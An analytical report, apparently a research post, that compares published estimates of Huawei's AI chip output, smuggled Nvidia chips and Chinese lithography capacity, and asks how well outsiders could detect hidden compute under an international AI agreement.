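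The Chinese government could still limit what companies publish from now on. Three state-owned shareholders together hold about a quarter of CXMT, and listing in Shanghai requires official approval. If Beijing began treating memory output as a military secret, outsiders could quickly lose access to these figures. The government cannot, however, order a Korean company to withhold its sales records from Washington.

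The larger gap is Huawei, which makes most of China's AI chips and has no listed shares. Its suppliers' accounts could help, but only if they separated Huawei's orders from those of other customers. SMIC's reported 2024 revenue of 57.8 billion yuan covers two wafer sizes and includes products unrelated to AI. Cambricon publishes accounts, but its best-known production figures come from press reports, which say that it aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, and that over half its orders come from ByteDance.

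Journalists have also been quick to find new Chinese suppliers. According to 곽 (2026), The Information, a US technology news site, reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, but did not name it. Reuters named the company two days later, according to *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026). The reports gave the planned output, about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and named SMIC and CXMT among the buyers. These are plans, and a company that wants to attract investors or impress officials has reason to exaggerate them. Still, the company's customers and production targets were public before it was three years old.

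### When China's share is small

Suppose none of this works and estimates of Chinese output remain poor. The error may still be tolerable if Chinese factories make only a small part of the world's AI compute. The number of missed chips, as a share of the world total, is

missed share = China-made share of world compute × size of the undercount

If outsiders believe that China-made chips provide 2 percent of the world's compute and the true share is 3 percent, they have missed 1 percent of the total.

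| Estimated China-made share of world compute | True number 25% higher | True number 50% higher | True number 100% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

The AI Futures Project thinks China could hide up to 1.4 percent of the world's compute at the start of Plan A. If that much hidden compute is tolerable, then as long as China-made chips provide less than 2.8 percent of the world's compute, undercounting that compute by 50 percent is tolerable too.

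It is probably below that now. Chinese companies hold 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI compute, depending on whether the count includes smuggled chips, and one forecast has Huawei's Ascend chips providing about a quarter of the compute China acquires in 2026. This suggests that China-made chips are roughly 1 to 3 percent of the world total. The estimate is rough because it applies one year's purchases to a stock built up over several years and leaves out smaller makers such as Cambricon.

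The share of world production that estimates miss could fall while Chinese output grows. Suppose the world makes 20 million H100e in the first year and 2.5 times as much each year after that, about the recent growth rate of sales. Estimated Chinese output starts at 0.5 million H100e and doubles annually. By the fourth year, China's estimated share of annual production has dropped from 2.5 percent to 1.3 percent. If true Chinese output is always 50 percent above the estimate, the missed share of annual production falls from 1.25 percent to 0.64 percent, while the missed output rises from 250,000 to 2 million H100e.

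Whether outsiders' knowledge has improved or worsened in this example depends on what an agreement limits. The falling share matters more if the agreement aims to keep any hidden project far behind the open ones, while the rising number matters more if it bans AI development above a fixed amount of compute. Under either of the stricter proposals discussed above, 2 million hidden H100e would be far too many.

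An agreement could also stop the growth in monitored chips that makes the hidden share fall. If the world's monitored stock stopped at 200 million H100e while an uncounted Chinese factory kept making 1 million a year, the hidden chips would pass 1.4 percent of the monitored stock in the third year. Plan A avoids part of this problem by letting the monitored stock grow. Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse under any agreement, because the same number of hidden chips can do more each year.

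Self-sufficiency is the biggest threat to the argument that China makes too small a share of the world's compute for an undercount to matter. That share is low today partly because China still imports so much of its compute. If China replaced those imports with its own chips and held 10 percent of the world's compute, a 50 percent undercount would miss 5 percent of the total, more than three times what the AI Futures Project expects China to be able to hide. The argument is strongest while Chinese factories are struggling, and foreign records of their purchases are also still available during that time.

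## How accurate estimates of Chinese output have been

Outsiders were unusually well placed to count Huawei's AI chips in 2025. Most of the memory came from South Korea, many of the logic dies came from Taiwan, and the firms that made these parts had sales records. Even so, published estimates of Huawei's output that year ranged from 200,000 chips or fewer to more than 800,000.

Estimates for US-designed chips are much easier to check. Compared with totals that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed in late 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales were about 7 percent too high for the generation that includes the H100 and about 15 percent too low for the next generation, Blackwell. For Huawei, Epoch had only analysts' estimates and no company totals to check them against.

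### Working back from foreign parts

Epoch AI gave the most weight to SemiAnalysis's September 2025 estimate because it was far more detailed than the others. It covers two chips, the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die and 64 gigabytes of HBM, and the 910C, which has two dies and 128 gigabytes. The HBM stacks that Chinese buyers had stockpiled held 16 gigabytes each, so a 910B needs four and a 910C needs eight.

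SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. That is enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited government sources who put the number at more than 2 million, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If the true number was close to 2 million, Huawei had enough TSMC dies for about 450,000 fewer 910Cs than SemiAnalysis thought.

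SemiAnalysis counted 13 million memory stacks supplied to China from all foreign sources, including 11.4 million that Samsung supplied directly. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the ceiling that SemiAnalysis published. Samsung's stacks alone would be enough for 1.4 million.

Huawei could use these stocks over several years. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. It thought Huawei had enough logic dies in 2025 for 1.2 million to 1.5 million chips, but that a shortage of HBM kept output below that.

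SemiAnalysis then forecast a steep fall. Assuming no smuggling, it expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory by the end of 2025 and Chinese suppliers to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

The stockpile figures don't show whether the memory had run out. SemiAnalysis's production estimates imply that Huawei's chips contained about 8 million stacks by the end of 2025. That would leave 5 million of the 13 million, enough for 620,000 more 910Cs. But other Chinese companies also bought HBM, and some is lost in packages that fail. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile and that 80 percent of packages work. Huawei would then have had 10.4 million stacks and used 10 million, leaving enough for fewer than 40,000 more 910Cs.

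Epoch AI made the same two assumptions but thought that Huawei had used fewer stacks, and arrived at 280,000. Analysts who agreed on the size of the stockpile could therefore differ by hundreds of thousands of chips in their estimates for 2026.

### Estimates for the same years

The published figures have to be converted before they can be compared, because some sources count chips and others count dies. By Epoch AI's method, a 910C equals about 0.78 H100e. Published specifications for the 910B vary, and the middle of their range gives 0.34 H100e.

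The lowest estimate for 2025 came from the US government. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; figure also reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Early in the year, the Financial Times had reported a plan to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

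Investment banks and journalists gave higher figures. An analyst at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, predicted 700,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Bernstein, a US research firm, also expected 700,000, split evenly between the two models. JP Morgan's estimate, in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, covers only dies from Chinese foundries. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) relies on people familiar with Huawei's plans, who counted dies the company already had in stock. After the year ended, the market research firm IDC put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

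| Source | 2025, as published | 2025, H100e | 2026, as published | 2026, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 chips or fewer | At most 160,000 | None | |
| Financial Times | 100,000 910Cs, 300,000 910Bs | 180,000 | None | |
| JP Morgan (Chinese-made dies) | 600,000–650,000 dies | 230,000–250,000 | 800,000–850,000 dies | 310,000–330,000 |
| Bloomberg | Up to 1 million dies, including 300,000 910Cs | Up to 370,000 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Up to 620,000 |
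| Bernstein | 350,000 of each chip | 390,000 | None | |
| Mizuho | 700,000 chips, mix not given | 240,000–550,000 | None | |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 chips | 560,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 200,000–230,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 530,000 | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |
| IDC | 812,000 chips, mix not given | 280,000–630,000 | None | |

For 2025, SemiAnalysis's figure is at least 3.5 times the Commerce Department's in H100e, but the two may not have counted the same thing. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have included only chips made entirely within China, without TSMC dies or foreign HBM. Bloomberg's report raises the possibility that the department may have counted only the chips Huawei was offering to customers. Huawei had told customers that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and it was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly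 for state-linked projects. The match between the 200,000 and the department's figure may be a coincidence, and Kessler's phrase "production capacity" fits neither explanation well.

Huawei's revenue provides a rough check. Its AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Arámburo (2026) summarised for Reuters. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, the average price was $37,500, well above the roughly $25,000 that Nvidia charged for the faster H100. If it sold 805,000, the average was about $9,300, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $8,500 for the average price of Cambricon's main AI chip that year. The revenue figure is therefore strong evidence against a total of 200,000 for all Ascends, but it can't distinguish 700,000 from 805,000. It also comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it.

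IDC's figure is within 1 percent of SemiAnalysis's. This is better evidence than the match between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, because Epoch AI drew on SemiAnalysis. IDC's count for Cambricon, 116,000 chips, is also close to the 117,436 units of all kinds that the company reported selling. But IDC may have taken its count from Cambricon's accounts, and Huawei publishes no equivalent.

Even a correct chip count leaves some doubt about computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, SemiAnalysis's 653,000 910Cs equal about 390,000 H100e instead of 510,000.

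### What happened to the 2026 forecast

Reports from 2026 suggest that Huawei's output is rising. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 units of a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million units for all Ascend chips, at least five times what SemiAnalysis forecast. It based its estimate on where the memory for each chip would come from. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million.

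| Chip | Likely source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Low-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that SemiAnalysis expected. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which probably uses no HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered that Huawei might turn to slower memory, but thought such chips would be unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model processes the user's input before writing an answer. That stage needs a lot of computation but relatively little memory bandwidth.

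A count of HBM stacks limits estimates only of chips that use HBM. Huawei avoided this limit by changing its chip design, so an outsider who counted every stack correctly would still have missed half of the estimated output. The number of missed chips overstates their usefulness, because a 950PR has about half the memory bandwidth of a 910C and is therefore poorly suited to generating a model's answer.

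Epoch AI's explanation is partly a guess. It is based on the chip's bandwidth and a picture, said to show the 950PR, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have made a custom memory for Huawei that shares some features with HBM.

The figure for 910Cs is weaker still, because it depends on how much HBM Huawei smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI estimated this from the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly sent HBM to China. It counted revenue above their usual level as smuggled HBM, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

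The revenue check also points to a higher number for 2026, though perhaps not as high as 1.5 million. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on the orders it had by the start of May. To bring in that much, SemiAnalysis's 300,000 chips would have to sell for $40,000 each, about the price of a current Nvidia chip with nearly seven times the peak speed of a 950. At 2025's average price, $12 billion would buy about 1.3 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs around $20,000. At that price, the 320,000 950DTs in its estimate would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving under $5,000 for each of the other chips. That seems low, so either the 950DT is cheaper, Huawei has taken more orders since May, or 1.5 million is too high.

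All the 2026 figures are still forecasts or targets. In September, Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs and that its Ascend 950 version was in large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If these super-nodes are the 384-chip systems that Huawei introduced in 2025, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That is a minimum for several years of production combined, and it is consistent with almost every estimate in the table.

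### Two developments that outsiders missed

In 2024, according to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through a shell company called Sophgo, although US sanctions had forced TSMC to stop making Ascend chips for Huawei in 2020. This supply should have been among the easiest things to detect because TSMC knew how many wafers it sold to each customer, but its records listed the wrong buyer. Engineers later took apart a Huawei 910C chip to see who made its parts and found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

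SemiAnalysis estimates that these dies could provide about 1.1 million H100e before packaging losses. That is more than twice the 500,000 H100e of the covert project in Plan A, and the company that made the dies was supposed to be refusing such orders. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei is still using shell companies to get networking chips and data-centre processors made at TSMC.

Because the wafers came from TSMC, analysts could at least estimate afterwards how many there were. Their estimates still differ by up to 900,000 dies, but they know roughly when the wafers left Taiwan and what Huawei used them for.

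The other surprise was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in late August 2023 while Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, was visiting China. The teardown firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made the phone's main processor on a 7-nanometre process, which US export controls were meant to deny it. Raimondo told Congress the following month that the news had upset her, but that the United States had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

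In this case, SMIC had bought its DUV machines from ASML without needing a shell company, and ASML had records of them. In 2022, TechInsights had already found that a bitcoin-mining machine contained an SMIC chip made on a similar process. SemiAnalysis notes that some of the DUV machines ASML is still allowed to sell to China can make 7-nanometre chips if the buyer accepts high costs and low yields. US officials knew what machines China had but underestimated what Chinese engineers would do with them, much as SemiAnalysis later underestimated how Huawei would respond to a shortage of HBM.

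Both times, US officials' public statements seem to have understated Chinese capacity. SMIC was on course for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, two years after Raimondo doubted that it could produce at scale. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and classified estimates may have been better. But officials who designed the export controls have a reason to describe Chinese output as small. SemiAnalysis, which argues for tighter controls, also presented its forecast that Chinese output would fall in 2026 as evidence that the controls were working.

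### Smuggled chips

Smuggled Nvidia chips provide another test, because outsiders have a good idea of how many chips Nvidia made. They don't know, however, how many ended up in China. Epoch AI compares its own estimate with two others, one by ChinaTalk and one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100e | 90 percent range, H100e | Top of range ÷ bottom |
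|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 46 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 | 6.8 |
| ChinaTalk | Total to end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI | Total to end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million | 5.4 |

The three estimates have fairly close medians, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, including the assumed number of chips each Chinese reseller handles. If CNAS was wrong about the resellers, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

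Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and blended the results. One calculation uses indictments and press reports about chips that left legal supply chains, and gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The other multiplies the number of resellers in China by the volume each handles, and gives 700,000. The two should agree because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer, and they roughly do, given their wide ranges.

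The least certain number in the first calculation is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI estimates this share at 10 to 80 percent, with a median of about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, the 282,000 H100e in known cases imply a total of about 350,000. If they detect 10 percent, the total is about 2.8 million. Neither total accounts for false allegations or chips that never reached China.

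The estimates also differ on which chips smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in physical chips and 54 percent higher in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips were from the newer Blackwell generation.

### The range for recent years

For 2025, smuggling is a larger source of uncertainty than Huawei's production. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for smuggled chips spans 1.1 million H100e, while its range for Huawei spans 170,000, from 450,000 to 620,000.

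The range for Huawei is narrow partly because Epoch AI trusted SemiAnalysis. The estimates from Bloomberg and Bernstein both fall below that range. A fairer range for Huawei's 2025 output would be about 370,000 to 560,000 H100e, with the high end 1.5 times the low end. This excludes the Commerce Department's figure, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's revenue; the Financial Times figure, which was a plan from early in the year; and JP Morgan's figure, which covers only part of Huawei's supply.

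Forecasts of Chinese output in 2026 range from 200,000 to 880,000 H100e, a factor of 4.4. The gap of 680,000 is larger than the covert project in Plan A. Forecasting a year's output is harder than estimating it after the year has ended, and some of this gap should close as analysts learn what Huawei shipped.

The gap between estimates of Huawei's output may not narrow as much for 2026 as it did for 2025, when analysts could check them against foreign suppliers' sales. SMIC makes the logic dies for the Ascend 950PR, and the memory probably comes from CXMT. For about half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, there may be no foreign sales record of either the logic dies or the memory.

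## When Chinese fabs could do without foreign lithography

ASML has a record of the machines that SMIC uses to print Huawei's logic dies. Outsiders can use that record to estimate how many wafers Chinese chip factories (fabs) could process, even where no foreign company has a record of the dies. This method works as long as China needs foreign machines to make advanced chips.

### What ASML's business in China shows

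ASML held 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines in 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. ASML's sales records therefore cover nearly every foreign immersion machine a Chinese fab could buy.

ASML publishes only part of what is in its books, including China's share of its machine sales by value each quarter. That share was 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 percent in the second, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). It rose to 23 percent in the third, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

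ASML expects China's share of its total sales to fall from 33 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026. Because its total sales are growing fast, its sales to China would fall by only about a sixth, from €10.8 billion to roughly €9 billion. If Chinese buyers spent the whole €9 billion on immersion machines at nearly $90 million each, they would get about 120. The true number must be lower, because the sum also covers older types of machine and maintenance.

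Licences give a much better count, but only to the governments that issue them. Since 7 September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion models, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Before then, Washington handled those licences, while the Netherlands already controlled the NXT:2000i and later models. Officials who process the applications should learn which model is going to which buyer.

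ASML also maintains the machines it has sold. Its engineers presumably know where each one is and roughly how heavily the fab uses it, and large orders for spare parts are probably a sign of heavy use. If ASML shares any of this with the Dutch or US government, that government knows a good deal more than the number of machines.

### From machines to wafers

A standard piece of arithmetic turns a number of machines into a number of wafers:

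wafers a month = machines × wafers an hour × hours × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

Uptime is the share of the month that the machine spends printing wafers. Exposures per wafer is the number of times each wafer has to go through an immersion machine before the chip is finished. As TrendForce explains, an immersion machine can print the features of a 28-nanometre chip in a single exposure. At 7 nanometres, the process SMIC uses for Ascend chips, it has to print some layers in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield.

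Suppose a fab has 20 lithography machines, each able to expose 150 wafers an hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the machines could make at most 2.16 million exposures. At 50 percent uptime they make 1.08 million. If each wafer needs 30 exposures, the fab finishes 36,000 wafers a month, or 1,800 per machine. These inputs are illustrative.

An analyst can look up an ASML machine's rated speed and ask former customers or engineers about the rest, but for a new Chinese machine the analyst may know only how many there are. The table holds the number of machines at 20 and the speed at 150 wafers an hour, and varies the other two inputs.

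| Uptime | 20 exposures per wafer | 30 exposures per wafer | 40 exposures per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27,000 | 18,000 | 13,500 |
| 50% | 54,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 |
| 75% | 81,000 | 54,000 | 40,500 |

The highest result is six times the lowest, even with the same number of machines. If the speed could also be anywhere from 75 to 150 wafers an hour, the lowest result would drop to 6,750 and the highest would be 12 times that. Neither range includes any assumption about yield or the share of wafers that carry AI chips.

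Company claims do little to narrow the range. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports a claim by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, that its machines on customers' production lines have an operating rate above 92 percent. At that rate, the 20 machines in the example would process about 66,000 wafers a month. But the figure is for dry machines, which print coarser patterns without the layer of water that immersion machines use, and SMEE has had years to make them reliable.

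A small number of machines could supply a covert project. On the assumptions used earlier for a hidden fab, a project the size of the one in Plan A's scenario needs about 7,000 wafers a month. At 1,800 wafers a month each, four machines would be enough. The number would fall to two at the best performance in the table and rise to 11 at the worst.

### China's own immersion machines

The company behind the domestic machines reported in July 2026 is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. It has no website and has published nothing about its operations, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Reuters drew the rest of its account from corporate and recruitment records and one unnamed source. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered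 capital. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei that shares its Shanghai address. Unlike CXMT, Aishengna is not selling shares to the public and need not publish accounts, so outsiders will probably have to rely on leaks for its production figures.

ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027, after about 5 in 2026. Its 2027 output would be about 15 percent of ASML's 2025 shipments.

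Accounts differ on how far along the first machines are. Reuters' source expected them to need further testing and said they were far from matching ASML's. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published a day later, reports that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that fabs were checking them. The trade publication Capacity reports that SMIC has been evaluating the design since September 2025, with 28-nanometre production as the initial target, and that most of the parts are Chinese, with a limited number imported.

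If all 25 machines worked as well as those in the illustration and could make 7-nanometre chips, they would process 45,000 wafers a month, which equals SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The other values in the table give a range of 17,000 to 101,000. In 2027, the machines are more likely to make 28-nanometre chips, and to make them slowly. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Reuters pointed out that making a handful of machines is very different from making machines that keep their accuracy and speed over thousands of wafers.

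China has built lithography machines that its chipmakers did not use. SMEE built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 and has sold almost none since. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. The AI Futures Project therefore advises paying little attention to announcements and watching whether chipmakers use the machines on real wafers. By that test, the July reports matter more than earlier ones because they name the chipmakers due to receive the machines.

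### EUV

Because export rules keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, outsiders can put the number of commercial EUV machines in Chinese fabs at zero, the firmest number they have about Chinese chipmaking. A domestic EUV machine would remove that certainty and make estimates of wafer output based on DUV machines less reliable. If a fab quietly added a few EUV machines, it would need fewer DUV exposures per wafer, so its DUV machines would turn out more wafers than estimated.

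Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-run Chinese project had finished a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could produce EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The builders used parts from old ASML machines and parts that intermediary companies had bought second-hand. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them.

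In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory, exhibited an EUV light source, which is one part of an EUV lithography machine. The claims about it come from the company's website, which lists the specifications, and from its staff, who spoke to Shangguan News, a site run by the publisher of the Communist Party newspaper Liberation Daily, at the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai on 14 October, according to 배, in *中 EUV 광원 시제품 국산화율 90%…양산까지 3~5년*. Langdao says that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese, the source produces more than 15 watts of EUV light and it can run for over 100 hours. The staff said volume production was three to five years away. HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？* reports that they named higher power and long-term stability as the main problems.

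Langdao did not switch the source on at the fair. In *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Tom's Hardware suspects that the company measured the 15 watts where the light is created, whereas ASML measures further along, after some light has been lost. The specifications support this, since a 1,000-watt laser that converts a little over 2 percent of its power into EUV light would produce about 20 watts, leaving little room for losses. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Langdao's source has about a seventeenth of that power, even on the more generous measurement, and a complete machine also needs extremely precise optics and a stage to move the wafer.

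### What outsiders could still count

Records of the foreign machines already in China will still exist when Chinese ones arrive. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. Suppose that all of them are immersion machines and that outsiders know each can process 1,800 wafers a month, for a total of 324,000 wafers a month. The next table adds Chinese machines whose performance could lie anywhere in the range given in the previous table.

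| Chinese machines added | Lowest total, wafers a month | Highest total, wafers a month | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 341,000 | 425,000 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 392,000 | 729,000 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 459,000 | 1,134,000 | 2.5 |

If Aishengna stayed at 20 machines a year after 2027, China would pass 100 domestic machines in 2031 and 200 in 2036, or earlier if that rate rose. Uncertainty about the total would grow gradually, but uncertainty about AI chips, which use a small part of it, may not. The 324,000 is about seven times SMIC's advanced capacity, because most immersion machines in China make memory or older kinds of chips.

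Chinese lithography machines could make China's advanced chip output harder for outsiders to estimate even before those machines can make advanced chips. A fab could give its 28-nanometre work to domestic machines and move its ASML machines to 7-nanometre work. Outsiders would still have a valid upper limit on advanced wafers, because only foreign machines could make them, but actual output would move closer to that limit without any new imports to signal the change. The limit would fail only when Chinese machines reached 7 nanometres.

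Analysts might then count parts and materials instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued several years ago that toolmakers depend on specialised components as much as chipmakers depend on tools. It singled out the light sources for immersion and EUV machines, and the optics for EUV. Each machine needs a light source, so a foreign company that supplied Aishengna's light sources would know roughly how many machines Aishengna was making.

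Outsiders could learn even more from sales of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that a fab spreads over the wafer before an exposure. Chinese companies make under 1 percent of the kinds that DUV machines need, according to the AI Futures Project, and every exposure uses some up, whoever made the machine. In the example with 20 machines, an analyst who knew how much resist the fab bought could work out that it made about 1.08 million exposures a month, without knowing the machines' speed or uptime. Only the number of exposures per wafer would still be unknown, so the estimate would run from 27,000 to 54,000 wafers a month, a factor of two instead of six. This works only if the supplier knows which fab used the resist and for which chips. The intermediaries who bought parts for the EUV prototype hid the real buyer, as Sophgo did for Huawei at TSMC.

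A fab also needs machines that deposit thin films on the wafer, etch patterns into them and inspect the result. Foreign sales of these machines are becoming a less reliable guide to Chinese chipmaking sooner than lithography sales are, because Chinese companies already make many of them. YMTC bought about half its equipment from US suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving to fabs built mostly with Chinese tools. Bernstein, as Soha reports, expects Chinese suppliers' share of the home market for wafer-making equipment to rise from 28 percent in 2026 to 52 percent in 2028. Goldman Sachs expects that market to grow from $44.3 billion to $60.7 billion over the same period. Together, the forecasts imply that foreign sales would slip from about $32 billion to $29 billion while Chinese sales rose from $12 billion to $32 billion. An analyst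 who watched only foreign suppliers would conclude that Chinese investment had stalled. Foreign sales of inspection tools may stay informative for longer, since CSET listed inspection with lithography among the areas where Chinese firms were weakest.

### Forecasts

| Who, and when | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
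| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s | Large-scale 5-nanometre production in the late 2030s |
| UBS, a Swiss bank, September 2026 | High-volume production of machines in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Langdao Silex staff, October 2026 | None | Light source in volume production in 2029–2031 |

Forecasts for DUV disagree mostly because they predict different milestones. UBS forecasts when China will be able to build immersion machines in quantity, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when chipmakers will use them to make 7-nanometre chips commercially. China could reach the first milestone around 2030 and the second five years later, which would make both forecasts right. The AI Futures Project points out that Patel's term "pre-commercial" is vague enough to cover ASML's own EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

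The AI Futures Project based its dates on ASML's history. It first measured how long the whole industry took to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018, which was 30 years. SMEE began work on DUV in 2002, so at the same pace China would reach 7-nanometre production in 2032. Other starting points stretch the date to 2038. The project also compared China's best machine with older ASML ones, and judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took 8 years from then to ship a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC was selling such chips after 11 years, so China would reach this stage between 2033 and 2036. The same two methods give 2037 to 2044 for EUV.

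The reports of Aishengna's production came a month later, but they change little because the AI Futures Project had already expected a machine in 2027 similar to one that ASML shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are that good, the matching method gives 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than a 2027 machine would. UBS compares China today with ASML around 2004, which by the same method would put 7-nanometre production at 2040.

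This method may give dates that are too late for DUV. ASML's machines and TSMC's 7-nanometre process developed together, and part of the wait was for TSMC to work out the process. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML machines, so a Chinese toolmaker only has to build a machine that fits SMIC's existing process. However, SMIC's yields are low, and its engineers may struggle to tell whether a fault comes from the new machine or from elsewhere.

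Chinese academics and executives, including some from YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, have proposed that China have a trial 7-nanometre line using only Chinese equipment by 2030, when the current five-year plan ends. The AI Futures Project reads this as consistent with large-scale use in the early 2030s. If so, records of foreign lithography tools would continue to meaningfully limit estimates of China's advanced wafer output for another five to ten years.

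### How export controls could change the dates

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would tighten controls on the machines that China can still buy. The original version, from April 2026, covered every immersion DUV machine. A House committee later approved a narrower text that would require US agencies to identify chokepoint equipment, such as DUV light sources, and to press allies to restrict exports and servicing. Neither chamber had passed the bill by mid-October. The Dutch government has since rejected it, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

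Tighter controls could slow Chinese toolmakers by cutting off imported parts and leaving them fewer new ASML machines to take apart and study. Controls on etching and deposition tools would also make lithography machines harder to test, since testers need every other step of the process to work.

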